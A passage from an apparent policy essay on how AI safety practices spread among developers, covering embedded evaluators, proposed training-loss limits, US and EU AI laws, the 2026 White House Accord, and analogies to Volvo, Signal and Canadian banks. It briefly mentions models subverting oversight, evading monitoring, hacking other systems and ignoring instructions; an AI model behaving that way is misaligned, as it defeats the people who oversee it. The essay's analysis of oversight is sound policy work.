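Two months later, OpenAI delivered a narrower programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months, with "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is looking for attempts by models to subvert their own training or oversight, or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), NPR judged the programme much more restrictive than the access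 Altman had promised.

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors without being forced to, but he agreed that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The Accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but not for employee-like access. So an agreement that six companies could all accept may have given OpenAI an easier standard than the one its chief executive had just set.

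OpenAI might have given some evaluators access even without Anthropic's pledge, since Apollo Research had already worked with the company to test methods meant to stop models from scheming. But Altman's wording and timing are hard to explain without the pledge.

Anthropic's own version has limits too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so evaluators see it privately and publish their conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's first assessment under this arrangement. If OpenAI copies the practice faithfully, its evaluators' published assessments will also lack important evidence.

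### When OpenAI went first

A company without Anthropic's reputation for caution can also start a race to the top. When Pachocki published OpenAI's training losses in November, he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. He thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this, and he linked to Amodei's pacing essay to explain what he meant by "shared". OpenAI was therefore responding to Anthropic's argument when it became more open than Anthropic.

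Outsiders then pushed Anthropic to respond. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Four days later, Kaplan released Anthropic's curve and described it as "responding in kind". Anthropic might have published something eventually anyway, but not in that form or that week.

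Pachocki wants to use these figures to slow development. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes his expectation that important new capabilities will appear when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Parekh's reading of the chart put OpenAI's unreleased model at about 0.73. At the recent pace of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about ten weeks and 0.68 in about four months, so developers would have to agree on a limit very quickly for it to have any effect.

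They would also have to agree on how to measure loss. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 130 units. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, the first has a loss of 1.0 per token and the second 0.72, so the second would hit a common limit much sooner even though it predicts no better. Measuring loss per character of the same text would remove this problem, but the companies would have to share a test text that none of them had trained on.

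Kaplan has deeper objections, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out:

- Loss misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic scores their overall ability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower score too, 137 against 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
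- A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as able. Evading the limit would cost almost nothing.
- A limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to make models misbehave. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

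He proposes tracking three more things alongside loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This set of measures is better but harder to agree on, because companies can dispute each of the three much more easily than a single number. Mowshowitz had complained a few days earlier that Anthropic said it preferred tests of capability but hadn't named one.

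Both companies were level at the frontier throughout this exchange, which probably mattered. If Cohere, which is behind the frontier, published its losses, nobody would call on OpenAI to respond.

### The story about recruits

Amodei's account of recruits telling rivals why they chose Anthropic is an anecdote. He refers only to "practice X" and doesn't name the practice, the recruits or the rivals. He is better placed to know what his recruits told him than why a rival changed its policy.

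Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but sees a flaw. Candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may praise a practice whether or not they care about it, and rivals may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. That would still spread the practice, but only until rivals found out. The mechanism also depends on winning people whom the leaders wanted to hire. A developer behind the frontier can do that if it has a distinctive mission, as LawZero does, but it will have fewer such recruits to show rivals that the practice matters.

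### What didn't spread, and what spread instead

In the same announcement, Anthropic lists what went wrong with its original plan. It had expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

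Governments moved slowly as well, and Anthropic found that the political climate had come to favour competitiveness and growth. The strictest precautions in its old plan turned out to be impossible for any single company to carry out alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls the level of security needed to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model "currently not possible".

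Anthropic was at or near the frontier throughout this period. If it couldn't create agreement about the danger from there, a developer with weaker models would have found it harder, because its models would have reached each threshold later.

Developers also adopted similar exceptions to their promises, a development Williams and Freund trace through Anthropic's policy. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent precautions.

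Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended some precautions for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy followed this approach a year later. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It made any adjustment conditional on confirming that the risk had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly and keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

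These clauses are similar enough that the companies may have borrowed from each other, although each also had its own obvious reason to want one. If Anthropic helped to spread frameworks, it may also have helped to spread the escape clause. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

The clauses also give careless developers more influence than careful ones. Suppose a new company releases a model that can help with biological weapons and has no safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its requirements, and Google DeepMind has a reason not to tighten its own. A careful developer with a weaker model can't trigger a similar tightening by its rivals. Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better precautions is a partial exception, and Williams and Freund would like other developers to promise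 the same. Leading developers could then be obliged to adopt a follower's better precautions, at least when doing so took little money or effort.

### Leaders in good practice behind the frontier

IBM is the clearest example of a company that leads on a responsible practice but not on capability. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. IBM scored 64 in May 2024 and 95 in December 2025, the highest score that year.

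Other companies didn't follow. The average score fell from 58 to about 40 over the same period. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. The researchers had made the questions harder and changed the set of companies, which explains part of the fall. They also published IBM's top score only in December 2025, so rivals had no time to respond to it in that edition. But IBM had already scored well above the average in 2024, and that didn't lead other companies to improve.

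One reason is that IBM has much less to lose from openness than a leader would. IBM sells to large companies that want to know whether a model's training data could get them sued, so disclosure helps it win customers. Disclosure also reveals little that leading developers could use, because their models are already stronger. OpenAI, by contrast, gave rivals useful information when it published its losses. A follower's example is therefore less persuasive when being behind makes a precaution easier, because a leader can fairly reply that it would lose more by doing the same.

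Two other companies that weren't setting the frontier, the South Korean company Naver and the American coding start-up Magic, also published safety frameworks early. Both did so in the summer of 2024, more than six months before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. But those three larger companies had signed the Seoul promise, as had Naver, and its deadline explains the larger companies' timing better than Naver's or Magic's example does.

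The known cases give little reason to hope that leaders will copy a follower's policies. They are weaker evidence about techniques, which leaders can adopt without caring who invented them.

### How voluntary frameworks became law

Laws can impose a practice on companies that would never have copied it. Anthropic credits the voluntary frameworks with helping to shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, as do Williams and Freund. At least two of these call for documents similar to the voluntary frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and companies that sign the European code commit to a "Safety and Security Framework". SB 53 became law two years after Anthropic published its first policy.

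| Law | Whom it covers | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), in force since January 2026 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same developers as SB 53, after late amendments | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
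| AI Act (European Union), with a code of practice that explains how to comply | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the law presumes to pose systemic risk; no revenue threshold | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws do more to spread the use of frameworks than to make them strict. A developer must publish its rules and follow them, but it largely chooses what they are. In California it can also change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so its better-known policy remains voluntary. The American fines are also small. At OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, a $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue. The maximum European fine would be about $1.2 billion, based on a full year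 at that rate.

The thresholds mostly exempt developers behind the frontier. Engineers estimate training operations by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens it learns from, then by six. One of IBM's 2024 models had 8 billion parameters and learned from about 12 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the American threshold and about a seventeenth of the European one. IBM has far more than $500 million in revenue, but this model doesn't make it a frontier developer under SB 53.

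Exempting weak models is reasonable, but the number of training operations is becoming a poor guide to which models are weak. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 therefore may not count some of the world's most capable models as frontier models. Anthropic would still have duties as a company if any of its models had crossed that threshold, but a newcomer that reached the frontier with efficient training might have none. A California department must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, and the threshold seems a good place to start.

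A law can also make one company's good practice compulsory for others over time. Signatories to the European code promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, so a better precaution can raise what regulators expect of everyone, even if a lower-ranked company invented it. This depends largely on whether regulators would accept a precaution that its inventor had shown to work only on weaker models.

### The Accord, the principles and the leaked bill

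The federal government has so far preferred promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control. Each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
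- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves room for later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

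Anthropic had promised outside evaluators before the Accord called for them, so its example may have shaped that part of the agreement. But Basu presents the Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. The clause on models that hack into other systems follows directly from incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. Those incidents probably did more than any company's good example to persuade the six companies to take part.

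Companies didn't need a frontier model to be included. Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed, though none of them was setting the frontier. All three are very large, while Cohere and LawZero, which are smaller, didn't sign. Size seems to matter more than technical rank for this sort of access, which is mildly encouraging for a careful company that grows rich behind the frontier.

Amodei has since asked for more than the Accord contains. In November he outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. According to Mowshowitz, who strongly agrees, Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law.

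A month earlier, Anthropic had seemed less demanding. Someone leaked a draft bill that it had shared with a few congressional offices, and safety advocates disliked it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered them publicly. Mowshowitz (2026) went through his answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and the two disagreed on three main points.

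Cimino wrote that a federal law should override state laws only narrowly, and only in exchange for a standard that was stronger overall. He promised to make it clearer that states could regulate evaluators and a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz thought this was an improvement but still didn't think the draft's federal standard was very strong.

Cimino and Mowshowitz also disagreed about how the government should stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block it, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support. Cimino compared this to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and wanted courts to guard against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that some AI accidents are irreversible, so the government should be able to block the model first and argue about it afterwards. He also pointed out that the developer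 would choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

The remaining dispute was over how much harm a model must threaten before the rules apply. Cimino said Anthropic had taken its threshold from California law, and accepted that it was probably time to revisit the threshold. That law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Mowshowitz regards such thresholds as compromises from a time when industry had more political power, before the attack on Hugging Face changed the debate.

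Cimino's defence of the threshold shows how a successful law can hold back the next one. Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53, and a year later it used the law's compromises as the starting point for a national bill. The episode also complicates the argument that a careful company should stay at the frontier to influence governments. Congressional offices took the draft seriously because it came from Anthropic, so a weak draft from Anthropic could do more damage than one from anyone else.

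### Influence without a frontier model

Bengio, who had neither a frontier model nor a large company, addressed the UN Security Council in the same autumn as Amodei and Altman. He had his Turing Award, decades of published research and the chairmanship of the *International AI Safety Report*, which dozens of governments support. Apollo Research doesn't build frontier models either, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified in the US Senate about misaligned AI.

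Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, before Anthropic led the field. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model at the time.

A speech doesn't create binding rules, and the Council hasn't passed any for AI developers, but it hasn't done so for Amodei or Altman either. A frontier company still has better first-hand evidence about the newest models, but embedded evaluators could supply much of it without building models themselves if the companies stopped redacting it.

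### Whether binding rules would make rank unimportant

In the earlier example, only the leader's system matters, and the careful developer C carries a 2% risk while its two rivals carry 10% each. The total risk is 10% if C never leads and 7.3% if it leads a third of the time, so C's leading reduces the risk by 2.7 percentage points. If a law forced precautions that cut the rivals' risk to 4%, the total would be 4% if C never led and about 3.3% if it led a third of the time, a reduction of only 0.7 points. If the law cut the rivals' risk to 2%, C's rank would make no difference to the total.

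None of the rules in force by December 2026 clearly does this. A law that requires companies to publish frameworks would leave the rivals near 10% if their frameworks were weak. Amodei's speed limit would do more, because it would also let a company take six more months for safety work without falling behind its rivals.

Even under strong rules, being at the frontier would still have some advantages. Legislators need advice on which precautions work on the newest systems, because a rule written for last year's models may miss new dangers. American and European laws also don't control what a Chinese developer does at home. A limit on capabilities would hold back the leaders more than the followers, so several companies might end up level at the limit. The least careful of them would then be the main concern for dangers that any capable system can cause.

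A careful company that expects strong laws soon can accept falling behind, because the laws will require its rivals to adopt the practices they would otherwise have copied from it. If the laws don't come, it has given up its rank for nothing. Anthropic's version 3.0 is based on the guess that strong laws won't come soon. Williams and Freund conclude from this that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should have been pushing for regulation harder than it was.

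## Safety-branded firms in cars, messaging and banking

Other industries offer decades of evidence about what happens to a careful firm that doesn't lead its market. Volvo became known for safe cars and Signal for private messaging, and Canada's big banks came out of the 2008 financial crisis with a reputation for prudence. In each case we can ask whether the careful firm survived, whether it determined what most people used, whether and how its practices spread, and whether total harm fell.

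All three firms are famous partly because something went well. A carmaker whose safety invention nobody copied would be much harder to find, so these cases are better evidence of how a practice spreads than of how often that happens.

### Volvo's belt in other companies' cars

Gustave-Désiré Leveau patented a four-point seat belt in France in 1903, but no design had caught on with carmakers by the late 1950s, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history by the German patent office (DPMA). Volvo's cars had fittings for a single strap across the chest, with a buckle at rib height that could injure the organs behind the ribs in a crash. Volvo's president had lost a relative in an accident partly because of the failings of such a belt, and in 1958 he hired Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats at Saab, to design a better one.

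Bohlin's belt had one strap across the chest and another across the hips, joined at a low point beside the seat, and was easy to fasten with one hand. Volvo began selling cars with it in the Nordic countries in 1959. According to the company's own account, *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, customers were sceptical at first, and Volvo didn't fit the belt to the front seats of every car it made until 1963. The same account states that Volvo opened the patent to all carmakers immediately, but Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* seems to place that decision around 1963.

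Volvo's car business has survived, though Ford bought it in 1999 and the Chinese group Geely in 2010. Volvo Cars reported a thin adjusted operating margin of 3.5% for 2025. It has never come close to determining what most people drive. It sold 710,042 cars in 2025, about 0.9% of the world total of 77.6 million given in Leatherbiz's *European car producers navigate problems to remain on track* (2026). S&P Global (2026) used a wider count of 91.7 million light vehicles, which puts Volvo's share below 0.8%. Volvo's sales then fell by 17% from a year earlier in the three months to November 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Volvo Cars'ın küresel satışları Çin ve ABD'deki zayıf talebin etkisiyle yüzde 17*.

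But nearly every carmaker now fits Bohlin's belt. The best evidence of the belts' benefit comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* combined crash records with estimates of how well each safety device works, and calculated that the devices together saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Belts account for 329,715 of those lives, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015).

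If 2% of the people those belts saved were in Volvos, a generous assumption for a company with less than 1% of world sales, then belts saved about 6,600 people in Volvos and 323,000 in other companies' cars. The estimate includes older lap belts, so not all of those lives were saved by Bohlin's design, but the proportion would be about the same without them. If Volvo had kept the patent to itself, it might have sold more cars, but it would almost certainly have saved far fewer people.

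It took a long time, however:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Volvo sells its first cars with the three-point belt |
| 1968 | The United States requires carmakers to fit belts in new cars |
| 1970 | Victoria, in Australia, becomes the first place to make people wear them |
| 1984 | New York becomes the first American state to do the same |
| 2012 | 86% of Americans wear a belt |

The 1968 rule at first allowed a separate shoulder strap, which many drivers left hanging, although University Volvo's *Automotive History 101*, a dealer's history, describes the rule as a requirement for Volvo's design. In the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore a belt. The last figure in the table comes from Safety+Health's *NHTSA*, a magazine report on Kahane's study, which also says that safety devices saved 115 lives in 1960 and 27,621 in 2012. NHTSA had previously put the total up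 to 2002 at 328,551, so about 46% of the lives saved from 1960 to 2012 were saved after 2002.

Ford, a much bigger company than Volvo, had tried to sell safety in 1956 with optional lap belts and padded dashboards. Chevrolet outsold it that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. Belts later spread despite Volvo's low market rank, after Ford's high rank had not been enough to spread them. Once the law required every carmaker to fit belts, none could lose customers to a rival by doing so.

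The death rate among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts, which prevented many deaths, were one of several reasons. But Americans were driving roughly four times as far by 2012, so annual road deaths fell only from about 36,000 to about 34,000. A precaution that makes each use of AI safer could similarly do little to reduce total harm, since AI use is growing much faster than driving did.

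### Signal's encryption in WhatsApp

Signal is a free messaging app run by a small nonprofit. It uses end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. Neither Signal nor a thief who breaks into its servers can read the messages. The phones also keep changing their keys, so a thief who steals today's key can't use it to read last year's messages.

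In 2016 Signal had millions of users, according to The Washington Post's *WhatsApp Announces Full Encryption on All Platforms* (2016). WhatsApp, which belonged to Facebook, had more than a billion. That April, Moxie Marlinspike, who led Signal's developer, then called Open Whisper Systems, announced in *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016) that WhatsApp had finished building Signal's encryption protocol into its app. The work took the two teams about a year and covered calls, group chats and attachments on seven kinds of phone. Users only had to install the latest version.

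Signal thus changed how more than a billion people communicated without winning them as users. It could do so because adoption cost WhatsApp very little:

- Open Whisper Systems had already designed the protocol and given the code away. It also helped with the installation.
- WhatsApp could change how phones scrambled messages while its users kept the same contacts and the same app.
- WhatsApp didn't make money by reading messages. It had charged some users about a dollar a year, and dropped even that in January 2016.

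WhatsApp's founders wanted to protect users' privacy. One of them, Jan Koum, had grown up in the Soviet Union and said he had a personal stake in it.

Facebook Messenger had the same owner as WhatsApp and could use the same free code, but the technique didn't fit the product as well. When Messenger adopted the protocol later in 2016, Signal acknowledged that it didn't encrypt every conversation by default. Users had to choose a secret conversation. Messenger kept people's chats on Facebook's servers so that they could read them on any device, which made encrypting everything a much bigger job. Facebook's parent company, Meta, began to do it by default only in December 2023, more than seven years after Messenger adopted the protocol. On WhatsApp, encryption took a year to reach everyone.

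WhatsApp also left out much of what makes Signal private. Encryption hides what people write but not whom they write to, when or how often. Signal keeps almost none of this information. When an American grand jury demanded a user's records in 2016, it could supply only the dates the account was created and last used. WhatsApp kept more, and a few months after announcing its encryption, it said it would share users' phone numbers and other account data with its owner, Facebook, partly to improve advertising. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, praised the encryption and criticised the new privacy policy in the same review (EFF 2016). WhatsApp adopted Signal's encryption, which didn't interfere with Facebook's business, but didn't publish its app's full code or become a nonprofit.

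Signal has survived on grants and donations, including $50 million that WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton provided in 2018 after he left Facebook. No regulator required anyone to adopt its protocol, and several governments would have preferred that no one use it.

It is much harder to say whether total harm fell, because nobody can count the messages that spies and criminals would otherwise have read. Encryption makes it far more difficult to read everybody's messages, but an attacker can still break into one person's phone and read the messages on it. WhatsApp discovered in 2019 that users of spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group had tried this on about 1,400 people. Independent checking also lagged behind adoption. As many as a billion people were already using the encryption protocol when the University of Oxford's *WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger, and the Signal app* announced the first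 in-depth analysis of it, which found no major flaws.

### Canada's banks in 2008

No Canadian bank failed in the financial crisis or needed capital from the government. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of Canada, gave several reasons in a speech, *Looking Back, Moving Forward* (2010). One was a limit on leverage. Canadian banks could hold assets worth at most 20 times their capital, which is the money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank at that limit would run out of capital after losing 5% of its assets. At many large American and European banks, the multiple rose by 10 to 15 between 2002 and 2007. A bank that went from 20 to 35 would run out of capital after losing less than 3% of its assets.

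Canada's limit on leverage was crude, since it treated a government bond and a risky loan alike, but it still worked when estimates of risk were wrong. International rules, by contrast, let banks hold less capital against assets that looked safe, and Carney pointed out that every failed bank had comfortably met those rules the day before it failed.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) disagreed about what mattered most. The IMF's *Canada* (2009) also emphasised capital. But Huang and Ratnovski's *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?* (2009) compared 72 of the largest banks in developed countries and found that the source of a bank's money was a better predictor of how it fared than its capital was. Some banks relied on ordinary deposits, which tend to stay in the bank. Others borrowed for short periods from financial firms, which stopped lending when they panicked. Their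 summary of the work, *Why have Canadian banks been more resilient?*, put Canada's banks in the top quarter for their use of deposits and found them otherwise broadly similar to banks elsewhere. Very low capital, below 4% of assets, also predicted trouble, so the two explanations are compatible.

The IMF's *Intensity and Effectiveness of Federal Bank Supervision in Canada* (2014) gives much of the credit for Canadian banks' caution to a strict regulator, created after several banks failed in the 1980s. It also describes limited competition among six big banks, whose steady profits may have made them more willing to accept strict rules. An AI developer at or near the frontier has no such protection from competition, so the same caution would put it at a greater disadvantage.

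Canada had a recession anyway. Its output fell by 3.4%, compared with more than 4% in the United States, on Carney's figures. An earlier Statistics Canada estimate put the declines at 3.6% and 3.8%. The damage came through trade. Cross, in *How did the 2008-2010 recession and recovery compare with previous cycles?*, found that Canadian exports fell by nearly 40% and that output shrank for eight months in a row, a post-war record. About three-quarters of those exports went to the United States, many of them to industries that had collapsed there, such as housing, a Bank of Canada official said in a speech reported by Knowledge Bureau (2014).

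Canada's sound banks made its recession milder. Canadian employment fell by 2.4%, against 6.1% in the United States, and households could still borrow, so their spending fell by only 2%. Canada regained its lost output within 18 months. But its banks had no control over the loans that American banks had made. The world lost an estimated 62 million jobs and more than $10 trillion in output, according to Wilkins (2018), in *Financial stability*.

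Some critics doubt that the banks survived without public help. Macdonald (2012), in *The Big Banks' Big Secret*, estimated that public support for them peaked at 114 billion Canadian dollars in March 2009, about 7% of Canada's GDP. The support consisted of loans from the Bank of Canada and the US Federal Reserve, and mortgage purchases by a Canadian government agency. At three banks, it at some point matched or exceeded the market value of all their shares, and at one of them, CIBC, it reached 148% of that value.

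The government responded that it had lent the money at competitive rates and made a profit for taxpayers, according to Global News' *Canada's big banks received $114 billion in 'bailouts'*. Carney had put the central bank's peak lending at just under 3% of the economy, compared with 8.5% in the United States and nearly 23% in Britain. Macdonald's estimate for the same loans works out to about 2.5%, which is consistent with Carney's figure. Most of the disagreement is about whether to count the other two programmes.

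The loans and mortgage purchases should count as help, though "bailout" is too strong a word. The mortgages already had government-backed insurance, so buying them added little to the public's risk. Comparing a loan with the value of a bank's shares also makes the loan look enormous. CIBC's $21 billion of support equalled about 6% of its roughly $350 billion in assets. Still, the banks needed cash that frightened private lenders wouldn't provide, and Macdonald is probably right that several would have been in serious difficulty without it. They survived because they were prudent and because two governments were still working well enough to lend to them.

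Other countries copied the Canadian approach only after the financial crisis. Basel III, the international banking agreement of 2010, required more and better capital and included a limit on leverage. The limit was weaker than Canada's because it lets a bank's assets and other exposures reach about 33 times its capital (a minimum capital ratio of 3%), although it defines both capital and exposures more strictly than Canada did.

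A careful AI developer could likewise survive a disaster that it couldn't prevent. Canada's banks were valuable after the crisis because there was still an economy to lend to, and a careful developer would be useful only after a disaster that left the economy similarly intact.

### What made the practices spread, and whether AI has it

Several things helped these practices to reach other firms, and only the belt had all of them.

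| | Three-point belt | Signal's protocol | Canadian bank rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable and cheap | Yes | Yes for WhatsApp, much less so for Messenger | The leverage limit was separable, but a base of loyal depositors wasn't |
| Free to copy | Open patent | Open-source code | Public rules |
| Visible harm | Tens of thousands of deaths a year | Leaks about mass surveillance in 2013 | Bank failures across the rich world |
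| A regulator | Made carmakers fit it and drivers wear it | Not needed | Essential |
| Time to learn | Decades | About a year for WhatsApp | Two rounds of bank failures |

Some AI precautions, like seat belts, can be added separately. A developer can add a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons, for example, without retraining the main model. The first version Anthropic published, in early 2025, added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, a bearable but not trivial increase. By comparison, NHTSA's *Mineta Announces Study* (2005) estimated that all the US government safety standards introduced since 1968 added $839 to the average car, a few per cent of its price.

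Other precautions resemble the deposits. A rival would lose time by copying a six-month wait, and it would have to change its main product to copy a different way of training the whole model, which is what LawZero ultimately wants. Messenger's seven-year delay suggests that firms are slow to adopt a good technique that doesn't fit what they sell. Bohlin's belt worked as well in a Ford as in a Volvo, but a safeguard that a developer has tested only on weak models may fail on a stronger one, which matters especially for developers behind the frontier.

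AI developers can already copy most of each other's safety techniques freely, since companies publish a good deal of their safety research and nobody needs a licence to train a classifier. But Signal could publish its entire method because its security depends on keeping only the keys secret, whereas a detailed account of a classifier's weaknesses would help the people it is supposed to stop. An AI company can therefore share a safety technique while keeping the evidence that it works private.

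Harm from AI has become visible, at least on a small scale, and the attack on Hugging Face helped bring about the White House Accord. But AI has nothing like NHTSA's statistics. Kahane could estimate the value of a seat belt because thousands of people had crashed with one and thousands without. No such figures exist for catastrophes that haven't happened, so nobody can show a reluctant company how many lives its precautions would save. The measures that do exist may mislead, just as the failed banks' capital figures did. If so, that is a good argument for crude limits that still work when a company has misjudged its own model.

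People also see seat belts as protecting themselves, and drivers who wear one do get most of the benefit. Similarly, WhatsApp protects its own users' privacy, and a bank's capital protects its own depositors. Even so, most Americans didn't wear seat belts until the law required it. Precautions against an AI catastrophe mostly protect strangers, so a regulator matters even more for AI than it did for cars.

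The 1968 rule required every carmaker to put seat belts in its cars. AI regulators don't yet impose a comparable requirement. California's law on AI safety frameworks is more like requiring carmakers to publish a seat belt policy and follow it. Under such a law, a carmaker that didn't want belts could have published a much weaker policy than Volvo's. The European code is somewhat closer to the 1968 rule.

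The comparison is most discouraging on how long safeguards take to spread, though some of it favours AI. Seat belts spread slowly partly because people keep cars for many years and had to get used to wearing them. A company that runs its model on its own computers can add a safeguard for all its users in an afternoon, much as WhatsApp did with an update. But people who have downloaded an old version of an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely without the safeguard.

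Road safety improved because engineers could learn from accidents. Crashes were frequent, each killed a few people, and they changed little from one day to the next, so engineers could test a safety measure and see whether it helped. Canada's bank regulator learned from the failure of some small banks two decades before the 2008 financial crisis. AI developers can likewise learn from agents that break into other companies' computers or ignore instructions, if the companies report what happened. But a new generation of models arrives every few months and may fail in new ways, and a capable system, unlike a car, might learn to get around a safeguard. If humans lost control of AI for good, developers would also have no chance to apply what they learned.

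A developer behind the frontier therefore has its best chance with inventions that resemble Volvo's seat belt, such as a monitor, test or classifier that rivals can add cheaply and a regulator could require of everyone. It would have to test them on models as strong as its rivals', so it would need access to a leader's models, whereas Volvo could test the belt by crashing its own cars.

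## How AI developers live off the frontier, and what they lose

A developer that hopes to invent the AI equivalent of a seat belt must first stay in business. Several AI companies have survived for years without setting the frontier. Most of them sell data protection, compliance with local rules or independence from foreign suppliers, and few customers choose them to reduce catastrophic risk. Their experience therefore shows what it is like to operate behind the frontier, but not what a company that put safety first would do there.

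### Aleph Alpha gives up on leading models

Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company founded in 2019, was for a while Germany's main hope for a home-grown rival to OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million from a group of mostly German backers, including Bosch and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Only a small part of that was investment in the company, and most of the rest was a research grant and promised orders. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, puts its total venture funding at about $126 million. Its revenue for 2023 was under €1 million, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

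In September 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped trying to build leading models and turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model wasn't enough of a business to justify the investment. He stepped down as chief executive the following year.

The company still trains small models and does research. Deutscher describes recent work on making models run faster and on stopping them from making things up when they answer questions using a customer's documents. Customers would pay for this work, but it has little to do with preventing catastrophes.

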